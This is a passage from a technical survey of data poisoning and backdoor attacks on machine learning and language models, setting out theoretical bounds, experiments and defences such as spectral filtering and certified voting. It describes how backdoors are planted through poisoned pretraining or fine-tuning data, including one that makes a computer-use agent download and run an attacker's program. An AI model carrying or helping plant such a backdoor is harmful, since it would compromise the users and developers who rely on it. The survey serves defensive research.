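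- Those f users are an honest minority, and f of the users who submitted −Δu are dishonest. The honest average is then −Δu + (2f/(N−f))Δu.

The submissions are identical in both cases, so the rule must return the same output. The two honest averages are 2fΔ/(N−f) apart, so that output is at least fΔ/(N−f) from one of them.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply this lower bound to a model with d = 10¹² parameters, where one user in a thousand is dishonest. They take Δ to be about √d, or 10⁶, so the error is at least about 1,000 and its square at least about 10⁶. They call one in a thousand extremely optimistic, since Facebook reported removing about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

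An error of 1,000 is only 0.1% of Δ, and the value of Δ is an assumption. A gradient has length √d if each of its d components is about 1, but the length depends on the loss and on the scaling of the parameters. If the developer clips every user's gradient to length 1, then Δ is 1 and the lower bound is 0.001 for a model of any size. However, the average of the clipped honest gradients may differ from the average of the original ones.

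The proof also puts all the disagreement in a single direction. If honest gradients of length 10⁶ instead vary equally in all 10¹² directions, the variance in each is about 1. The filter's error is then of order √0.001, or about 0.03, ignoring constants. But its guarantee requires on the order of d/ε = 10¹⁵ users, which is far more than the world's population.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect honest users' gradients to differ widely because people complete the same sentence in different ways, and a single user supplies too little text to estimate a gradient with so many components. They accept that robust training is possible when most users are honest and each supplies enough data from the same distribution. The case for impossibility therefore depends on how honest gradients differ, which the number of parameters alone does not determine.

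They also argue that secure training must be at least as hard as robust averaging, because averaging is a special case of learning. This is true of a method that secures every learning problem, but a particular network trained on particular data could be easier to secure. The lower bound also concerns the error in a gradient, which is not the same as a harmful change in the trained model.

### Whether poisoned data can imitate any gradient

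In the lower bound, dishonest users can submit any vector, but a data poisoner can only submit examples. In federated learning, where users train on their own devices and send gradients to a central server, an attacker can send any vector. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that this extra freedom sometimes makes no difference to the final model.

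"An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks" studies personalised learning, in which each user has a local model and a penalty pulls the local models towards a shared one. Its theorem assumes convex losses, a constant step size, and that a user who supplies enough honest data eventually gets a local model that fits those data, whatever the others submit. Under these conditions, an attacker can steer the shared model to a chosen target with a converging sequence of false gradients if and only if poisoned data can bring it arbitrarily close to the same target.

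To turn a gradient attack into a data attack, the attacker first finds a local model that would pull the shared model the same way the false gradients do in the limit. The attacker then labels many inputs with that local model's predictions. By assumption, the system learns the local model from these data, and the local model then pulls the shared model to the target. The theorem does not bound the amount of data needed, but Farhadkhani and colleagues report that very little data was enough in their experiments.

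Boudou and colleagues found that arbitrary gradients can do more harm than poisoned data, but they measured generalisation error for a single shared model with a fixed amount of data on each computer. The equivalence between the two attacks concerns the shared model's final parameters when the attacker can supply as much data as needed. Its proof does not apply to deep networks, because their losses are not convex and their users have no guarantee of getting the model they want.

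Farhadkhani and colleagues also found a simple defence, which is to make the penalty proportional to the distance between the local and shared models rather than to its square. Under a squared penalty, a local model's pull on the shared model grows without limit as the distance between them increases. The change gives every user's pull the same maximum, much as in a geometric median.

### Parameter count and manipulation

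A limit on each user's pull does not always protect a model with many parameters. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studies linear and logistic regression trained with either the geometric median of the gradients or the average of clipped gradients. Let H be the number of honest examples, P the number of poisoned ones and D the number of parameters. Hoang proves that if

D ≥ 169H²/P²,

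the attacker can make any chosen parameters a stationary point, with probability at least 1 − 2/D. The theorem assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in every direction and that H is at least 6,272 × D ln D.

The argument is simplest for the geometric median. In many dimensions, honest gradients point in nearly perpendicular directions, so after rescaling to length 1 they mostly cancel, and their sum has length at most about 13H/√D. The attacker adds P examples that the target model fits perfectly, so their gradients at the target are zero. The geometric median is zero if the number of zero gradients is at least the length of the honest gradients' sum, so P ≥ 13H/√D is enough, which rearranges to Hoang's condition. In linear regression, the poisoned inputs can follow the same distribution as the honest ones, so only the labels distinguish poisoned examples from honest ones.

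With 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, the condition holds for models with at least about 1.7 million parameters, and Hoang concludes that linear models of this size trained on web data are highly insecure. But at that size the theorem also requires about 150 billion honest examples, and so 1.5 billion poisoned ones. A variant for models with more parameters relative to the data requires P ≥ 728√(H ln D), where P is the number of poisoned examples, H the number of honest examples and D the number of parameters. With 13 billion parameters and 156 million honest examples, it requires about 44 million poisoned examples. Hoang's result therefore can't explain a backdoor that took only 250 poisoned documents.

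A stationary point also matters only if training reaches it. Hoang's theorem shows that descent would stay at the attacker's parameters once it reached them, but not that it would reach them from an ordinary starting point.

Hoang suggests that the problem may affect any reasonable way of combining gradients, since one poisoned gradient can be about √D times as influential as an honest one. For linear regression, filtering is a counterexample. The clean gradient at the attacker's target is proportional to the target's distance from the honest parameters. Under the moment conditions that Diakonikolas and Kane describe, the filter's error is of order √ε times that distance when the distance is large. For small ε, the estimated gradient therefore cannot be zero at the target, so descent does not stop there. Even a plain average would escape this attack, because adding 1% of zero gradients shortens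 the clean gradient by only 1%.

Hoang proposes training on fewer features, which gives the attacker fewer directions to exploit. In experiments using linear classifiers with random features on images of handwritten digits and clothing, adding features let the model fit the honest data better but also gave the attacker more room to manipulate it.

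## What poisoning experiments on deep networks show

Bounds on average error limit the loss of overall accuracy but allow almost any prediction on a single input or on inputs with a rare trigger. Experiments that try to lower overall accuracy, change chosen predictions or plant backdoors therefore test different parts of the theory.

### Average accuracy

To lower a network's overall accuracy, an attacker has to anticipate how the poison will affect training. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treated this as a game in which the attacker moves first and the developer responds by training. Their method produced tens of thousands of poisoned examples together, whereas most earlier methods produced them one at a time.

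In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how the damage grows with ε. They pretrained language models on partly corrupted text and compared each with a model of the same architecture, trained on the same schedule but only on clean text. They measured damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The increase was approximately *Cε^a*, with *C* and *a* fitted to the results.

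If the damage grows as ε^a, then a = 1 means it is proportional to ε. A theory that treats training as smooth predicts a = 2. The poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the clean loss rises with the square of that shift because it is flat at its minimum. For example, if the clean loss is θ²/2 and the poison adds −εθ, the minimum moves from 0 to ε and the clean loss rises by ε²/2.

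The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed during training. They started near 1, then fell in smaller models and rose in larger ones, so damage was roughly proportional to ε only early in training. An exponent below 1 is a disadvantage for the developer, because removing a given share of the poison removes a smaller share of the damage. If the exponent is 0.5, removing 99% of the poison removes only 90% of the damage.

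Halder and colleagues show that such exponents can arise when rare examples carry much of the information. In their simplest model, each example affects only one parameter, and a cut-off limits its influence, much like clipping. A single poisoned example can dominate a parameter that has only a few clean examples, but has less effect when there are many. For one type of heavy-tailed data and the best choice of cut-off, the exponent is 0.5 when clean examples are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful. Applying this explanation to language models requires further assumptions. The experiments also used higher poison rates than most backdoor studies, so the fitted law may not hold for very small ε.

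### Chosen predictions

A targeted attack barely affects average accuracy, because one changed prediction in a test set of 10,000 images lowers it by 0.01 percentage points.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* includes 900 targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers tried to get each of 100 target images, all planes from the test set, classified as each of the nine other classes. They made imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images and left the labels correct. They chose the changes by gradient matching, which aims to make training on the altered images have much the same effect as training on the target image with the wrong label.

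Each attack had eight trials with different random starting values. The average success rate was 79%. About 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of their trials.

Images that clean networks consistently classify correctly are harder to poison. The researchers trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often they classified each image correctly during training. For the most consistently classified images, the average poisoning success rate was as low as 47% for some target classes, compared with 94% for the least consistently classified.

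The difficulty of an attack also depends on which class the attacker wants the model to predict. To estimate this difficulty without running an attack, the researchers calculated how large a single gradient step would have to be to change the prediction. They then used Lu and colleagues' cancellation test to find the smallest share of poisoned data that could make the resulting parameters stationary. Developers could use these estimates to decide which predictions need the most protection.

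These attackers knew the training data, the architecture and the training procedure. Attacks designed on a substitute network succeed much less often. The high success rates are consistent with the theory of targeted poisoning, in which the best achievable error is of order εV, where V is the VC dimension. At ε = 1%, this error rate gives no useful guarantee once V reaches about 100, and a ResNet-18 has millions of parameters.

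### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues tested whether the success of a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they trained three models with different random seeds for each number of poisoned documents. This produced 72 models, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens.

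The researchers measured the backdoor by having each model continue 300 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the output. Even an increase of 50 indicated noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack did not succeed at any size with 100. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in small and large models, after they had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

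The researchers then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to plant a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The amount of earlier clean training made little difference. Four fully poisoned batches were enough whether training resumed from the checkpoint at 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches, with the same learning rate (step size) for each. Four batches contain about 4,000 examples, which fits the earlier finding that poison is less efficient when attackers pack it densely into batches.

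The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Using a formula fitted to these results, they estimated that 80% success required about 30 poisoned examples for the smaller set and 34 for the larger. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so this one is unreliable outside the tested range.

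The learning rate had a larger effect. Raising it 16-fold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20 when GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples to switch languages. Poisoned examples were most effective when spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they all came first, 100,000 subsequent clean examples reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

In pretraining, clean data removed the German backdoor more slowly. The success rate declined over at least 1,700 further steps, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into earlier batches. They also trained the models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This brought the success rate close to zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know about a backdoor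 cannot choose training data to oppose it.

A poisoned Pythia model's accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was within one percentage point of the original's. This fits the theory, since a small ε limits average damage but not how the model behaves on inputs containing a rare trigger.

### A backdoor that survives post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor and a fuller post-training process. They pretrained Qwen3-architecture models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by issuing commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

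One trigger was a string that does not occur in ordinary text. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear naturally in a user's request. The table gives the success rates after all post-training. In the third column, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 responses contained the malicious command.

| Parameters | Trigger | Any of 32 responses | Single response |
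|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-response rate is relevant to an attacker who can try many times, but the single-response rate better reflects a single encounter. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the runs differed greatly. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the 32-response rate ranged from 24% to 84%.

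Prompts also differed in how easily they set off the backdoor. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 1.8% per response would give roughly 40% of prompts at least one success in 32 responses. The actual figure for the rare string was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts.

Post-training had three stages: fine-tuning on example responses, training on preferences between pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the 32-response rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Poison documents that described the planted behaviour in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations, which reached only 3.2% in the same model.

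As in the earlier experiments, the poisoning could not be detected from average performance. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after poisoned pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger.

This backdoor never succeeded with 250 poisoned documents in a single run at each of the three model sizes. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to the rare string on 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts.

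With 50,000 documents, the rare string worked on 21% of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but on only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, which had 2.5 times as much training text. Dilution could explain the difference, but so could chance, since each figure comes from one run.

### Number, share and contrast

Several smaller studies also find that success depends on the number of poisoned examples. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant hidden tool calls. No backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), about 50 poisoned examples in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 were enough to make models agree to harmful requests. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports an even sharper transition for an adapter,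 a small set of extra weights added to a model. Success was barely detectable with 15 poisoned examples and exceeded 90% with 23.

| Experiment | Training | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Adapter fine-tuning | 15 | 23 |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fine-tuning, 1 and 8 billion parameters | 20 | 50 |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | Pretraining, 0.6 to 13 billion | 100 | 250 |
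| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning, 4 billion | Under 750 | About 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, file path | Pretraining, 4 billion | 250 | About 500,000 |

The table shows that the figure of 250 documents does not hold generally. The number needed depends on the behaviour, the training method and the standard of success. The comparison is limited because the studies define success differently, and Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger in the largest model between 250 documents and the full amount. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a backdoor in coding agents sometimes worked at poison rates of 10% or less on tasks like those in its poisoned data, but it worked on unfamiliar tasks only at higher rates.

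Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in response to requests that all mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, in response to requests that didn't mention Michael. The model now answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

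They explain this with a regression model in which training determines how much of a behaviour comes from the task and how much from the trigger. Suppose the task has a feature of size 1, the trigger has a feature of size 0.3, and training minimises the squared error plus 10 times the sum of the squared weights. With 500 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the task produces most of the behaviour, and the trigger on its own produces only 8%. With unlimited clean examples of the same task added, the task produces none of the behaviour and the trigger produces 82%.

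This model also explains why an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With only five, the trigger would produce 4% of the behaviour, however much clean data the developer added. Clean examples strengthen the backdoor only if they resemble the poison but lack the trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that unrelated instruction data weakened it. A developer who tests a suspicious data set by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once other data are added.

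### What the theory does not explain

Local contamination can't explain why 250 documents work and 100 do not. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, the local contamination rate is 1 in both cases, and the theory does not predict whether SGD will learn the attacker's response. Souly and colleagues did not test any number between 100 and 250, so the exact threshold is unknown.

Granziol's formula for linearised networks shows one way the number of poisoned documents could matter more than their share of the data. If m of n documents are poisoned and both kernel similarities equal 1, the poison changes the output by m/(nλ + m) of the amount the attacker wants. As the data grow, the attacker needs proportionally more documents if the penalty λ stays fixed, but only the number matters if λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the formula predicts that the effect grows gradually with m. When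 nλ = 100, for example, 100 documents produce 50% of the intended change and 250 produce 71%.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) examines how learning new features affects a backdoor attack. In a linear model, training gives the trigger a weight proportional to εα, where α is the trigger's strength, so applying the trigger changes the output in proportion to εα². An attacker with a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect. If the model can learn a feature that responds to the square of the trigger, the change is proportional to εα⁴, and a trigger about 3.2 times as strong is enough. In both cases, the effect on clean accuracy is of order ε².

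Their result helps explain why networks that learn features are vulnerable to small fractions of poison, but not why the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays constant as models grow. Between the 600-million and 13-billion-parameter models of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned fraction ε fell by a factor of 22. By the fourth-power rule, the attacker would have needed a trigger 2.2 times as strong, yet the same trigger worked at every size.

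The effect of model size is also unclear. Hu and colleagues trained all their main models on the same amount of text and poison, and attack success rose with model size. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports no consistent pattern across models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B resisted a backdoor that caused misclassification, with success rates of 2 to 15%, but was the most susceptible model to a backdoor that removed refusals.

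Hu and colleagues expect far larger production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they could not afford to test this. They also planted only a fixed command. It is unknown whether poisoned pretraining data can plant equally durable but more flexible behaviour, such as adding subtle flaws to whatever code an agent is editing. Many developers now add a later phase of pretraining on higher-quality data, and its effect on such backdoors is also unknown.

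## Filtering learned features and certifying predictions

Developers can protect a deep network without a theorem about the parameters that training on poisoned data produces. One way is to train the network, use its internal features to find the poisoned examples, and retrain without them. Another is to prove that no attack below a certain size could have changed a particular prediction.

### Spectral signatures

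The filtering algorithm for means detects poison by the extra variance it creates. It finds little in raw images, because clean images vary so much that a small trigger hardly adds to the variance. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) applied the idea to learned features, the numbers that one of the network's last layers computes for each image. The trigger reliably predicts the attacker's label, so training tends to amplify it in these features. The poison is then detectable in the spectrum of the features' covariance matrix, which gives the method its name.

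1. Train a network on the whole training set.
2. For each label, compute the features of all examples with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared component in that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

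Suppose a fraction ε of the examples with some label is poison, and neither the clean nor the poisoned features have variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter works if the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε. At that distance, the poison adds nearly 6σ² to the variance along the line between the means, so the direction of greatest variance must lie close to that line. A threshold on the scores then catches all but about a fraction ε of the poison, while flagging only a fraction ε of the clean examples. For ε = 5%, the guarantee requires the means to be at least about 11σ apart.

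Tran and colleagues added a trigger shape of one or a few pixels to 250 or 500 CIFAR-10 images and mixed them with the 5,000 clean images of the target class. With 250 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 74–99.8% of triggered test images. The filter left at most 57 of the 250 in the data, and usually fewer than ten. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was usually within one percentage point of the rate for a clean network. The filter also removed all the poison from a class that combined cats and dogs, whose clean features vary more. Tran and colleagues report that existing methods for robust optimisation, including *Sever*, did not reliably detect the same poison.

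### Clean variance that hides the poison

The filter scores examples only along the direction of greatest variance, and the poison may be shifted in a different one. Suppose the clean features have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 1% of the data is poison, shifted by 30 in the second direction. The shift raises the variance there from 1 to about 10, still far below 100, so the filter scores examples along the first direction, where the poison looks normal.

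Rescaling the features so that the clean data have variance 1 in every direction solves this problem. The second direction then has the most variance, and the poison lies 30 standard deviations from the clean mean. But the developer doesn't know which examples are clean, so *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) estimates the clean covariance with a robust estimator, rescales the features and then removes the outliers. Its outlier score combines the length of an example's rescaled feature vector with the vector's component in the direction of greatest variance.

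They compared the two filters on CIFAR-10, using truck images with one altered pixel and the label "deer". The table gives the share of triggered test images that the network assigned to the attacker's class.

| Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 83% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older filter made the backdoor stronger because it removed clean images and left the poison in place. SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison in these tests and in others with different triggers.

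The theory does not explain this success. The robust covariance estimator's guarantee requires normally distributed data and on the order of d²/ε² examples in d dimensions. The features had 4,096 dimensions, so at ε = 5% the formula gives about 7 billion examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while each class had 5,000. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep only the leading directions, typically fewer than 100, but even 50 directions would require a million examples. No fixed number of directions worked against every attack, so they choose the number that gives the highest average outlier score. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later gave the first theoretical justification for this kind of filtering, in a simplified setting.

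### Poison that does not stand out

In mean estimation, poison that escapes the filter is nearly harmless, because poison that adds little variance cannot have moved the mean far. This reasoning does not apply to backdoors, where the harm is the network's response to a trigger rather than a shift in its average features. The network can still learn that response from poisoned examples whose features look ordinary.

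In an early example, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral filter on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers specified which class contained the poison and let the filter flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it flagged none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirm that clean and poisoned features form separate clusters under a wide range of known attacks. But they also show that an attacker who controls only some of the training data can suppress this separation and keep the backdoor effective. The separation condition is therefore an assumption about the attacker as well as the clean data.

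Researchers now apply spectral signatures to language models trained on code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%, and warns that developers might prefer the poisoned model to a clean one. The spectral signature method still processes the training set one label at a time, but the documents used to pretrain a chatbot have no such labels.

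The separation condition is very demanding unless the developer can group the documents. With 250 poisoned documents among 156 million, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the means would have to be about 1,900σ apart. If the developer could isolate a group of 10,000 clean documents that also contained all the poison, about 16σ would be enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter may work at smaller distances, though without the theorem's guarantee.

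### Partition and vote

A certificate against poisoning requires no assumptions about what the poisoned examples look like. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain one by limiting how many models each training example can influence.

1. Assign each example to one of k parts by a hash, a number computed only from the example's own content.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples.
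3. For a new input, let the k models vote, and output the label with the most votes.

Inserting or deleting an example changes one part, and so at most one vote. The hash ensures that inserting an example doesn't move any of the others to a different part. If a vote switches from the winner to the runner-up, the margin falls by two, so the prediction can withstand half as many changes as the margin, rounded down. If 35 of 50 models vote "cat" and 10 vote "dog", the margin is 25 and the certificate is 12. After 12 switched votes, "cat" still wins by 23 to 22. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

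The developer can compute the certificate from the poisoned training set. If the certificate is 12 and the attacker made at most 12 changes, running the same procedure on the clean set would have given the same label. The guarantee also holds for an input with a trigger, so, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, a backdoor attack within that limit can succeed only if the trigger would have fooled the models without any poison in the training data.

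Levine and Feizi tested small convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
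| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |

More parts allow a larger margin but leave each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts reduced the certificate because the models became much worse. Even with 50 parts, accuracy was 70%, far below the 92–93% of the ordinary networks that Tran and colleagues trained on the same images.

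Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can learn features from all the images and use only its own part of the labels. Levine and Feizi used this method on CIFAR-10 to certify predictions against 392 label changes, with 89% accuracy. This version does not protect against inserted documents.

### The cost of tolerating 250 documents

A prediction needs a margin of about 500 votes to withstand 250 inserted documents. That requires at least 500 models even if they all agree, and 1,250 if 60% vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up.

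The 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiments trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that data into 500 parts leaves 520 million tokens per model, which suits a model with 26 million parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. With 1,250 parts, the suitable size falls to about 10 million parameters. Larger models could train on the same parts, but the amount of text per model would not increase, and every answer would require running all the models.

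Generated text is also harder to certify. If the models vote on each token, the certificate for a whole answer is the smallest certificate among its tokens. Prose often allows several good continuations, so some votes will be close even when every model is sound. Voting therefore works better for questions with a few possible answers, such as whether to run a command, than for essays.

Identical copies of a document have the same hash, so they land in the same part. If the 250 documents were exact copies, they could change only one vote. An attacker can easily avoid this by varying the text.

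*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example to train several models according to a fixed plan. Bagging, another variant, trains each model on a random sample of the data, and its guarantees hold only with high probability.

### The lethal dose conjecture

A voting certificate is large when a model needs little data to answer correctly. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that the need for data limits every defence. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict an input's label accurately, then no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. Above that number, a random sample of n training examples will usually include a poisoned one.

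They prove the rule in several cases. In one, m inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner has to memorise each label. It needs on the order of m clean examples to have a good chance of seeing a particular input, and the attacker needs to corrupt only about N/m examples to control that input's label.

The rule helps explain why a trigger's rarity does not determine whether a defence is possible. If the correct answer after a one-in-a-billion phrase is an unrelated fact, a learner needs about a billion documents to find it, and a corpus of 156 million tolerates no poison. But if the correct behaviour is to ignore the phrase, a model may learn this from ordinary text. If 300,000 documents are enough for that, N/n is about 500 for the same corpus.

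If the rule is right, partition and vote is optimal up to a constant factor, and better learners would give better certificates. Wang and colleagues used stronger data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, their models matched the earlier accuracy with half the data, which let them double the number of parts and roughly double the certificates. On traffic signs, the certificates more than tripled.

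The conjecture fails for noisy labels, however. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time and the task is to name the more likely side. A learner needs about 4,100 tosses to be right 90% of the time, so with a million tosses the rule allows about 240 poisoned ones. But heads lead by about 20,000 in a million tosses, and an attacker would have to insert that many tails to reverse the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows as the coin becomes fairer, so multiplying the rule's limit by a constant cannot fix it. Partition and vote would certify only about 100 changes here, because each model reduces 4,100 tosses to a single vote.

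### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a randomised procedure can reveal about any one training example. As *Abstract Gradient Training* sets out, the definition compares two data sets, A and B, that differ in one example. For every set S of possible outcomes, a private procedure must satisfy

P(outcome from A is in S) ≤ e^a × P(outcome from B is in S) + b.

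Here a measures the privacy loss and b allows a small probability of failure (the usual symbols are ε and δ). A procedure that depends so little on each example also limits what a poisoner can do. If b = 0, changing m examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(ma).

Suppose private training produces a network that labels some input "cat" with probability 0.9 over the randomness in training. All other labels together have probability 0.1. After m changes, their total probability is at most 0.1e^(ma), so "cat" remains the most probable label if m is below 1.61/a. With a = 1, this certifies one change. Certifying 250 would require a below 0.0064, which takes much more noise in training. The developer would also have to train many networks to estimate the 0.9, since a single network is one random draw.

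Chornomaz and colleagues note that their randomised learner, a Gibbs posterior, resembles the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy. The ρ̃-posterior of Khribch and Alquier is private for the same reason. Replacing one of n observations changes every comparison R̂(θ, θ′) by at most 2/n. With λ = n/8, this changes each parameter's weight by a factor of at most e^0.25, and its probability by a factor of at most e^0.5 once the weights are rescaled, so a = 0.5. If 90% of the posterior agrees on a prediction, more than half still will after an attacker replaces any three examples.

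This certificate holds for every input, including triggers, and for any sample size. Raising it from three examples to 250 would require a λ nearly 80 times smaller, which would increase the complexity term in the posterior's bound on average error by about the same factor.

### Following the training run

Voting and differential privacy both require developers to change how they train. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses an ordinary training run. For each parameter, the algorithm keeps an interval containing every value an attacker could have produced so far. At each step, it bounds the gradient over all parameters in these intervals and all permitted changes to the batch, then widens the intervals accordingly. After training, it looks for the worst behaviour that any parameters in the final intervals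 could cause, such as the highest possible error or backdoor success rate.

If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the developer must clip each example's gradient, because otherwise the intervals could be infinitely wide. Suppose the batch size is 100, the step size is 0.1 and clipping keeps each gradient between −1 and 1. An attacker who replaces one example in a batch can change the average gradient by at most 0.02, and the parameter by at most 0.002. If this happens in every batch, the parameter can be off by 2 in either direction after 1,000 steps. The true interval can be even wider, because a change in the parameter alters the gradients of clean examples at later steps.

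The intervals are always valid, but they can be much wider than necessary because the algorithm assumes the worst case for each parameter separately, although the poison that pushes one parameter up may push another down. It also assumes that the attacker can use their full quota of examples in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues demonstrated the method on energy consumption, medical images and autonomous driving. *Abstract Gradient Training* uses the same approach, and its bounds weakened as networks grew.

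*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness by expressing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Some of the variables are whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for whether the attacker changes a given example. If the solver finishes, it has provably found the worst possible attack.

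So far this works only for tiny models. All the experiments used a single linear layer, trained on 80 iris flowers, 320 diabetes patients or 100 points in two interlocking half-moons. In the half-moon task, the solver could prove its answer optimal within an hour only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. There are 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. When the solver runs out of time, it still gives a valid bound. The earlier interval methods certified 0% accuracy in all these experiments, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small data sets.

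Both methods certify a single training run with a known random seed and order of examples. The exact method also assumes that each poisoned example has the same position in that order as the example it replaces.

### How certificates differ from contamination bounds

The table compares these guarantees with the bound for the ρ̃-posterior, a typical Huber-type result.

| Guarantee | Limit on the poison | What it covers | Assumptions about clean data | Model it covers |
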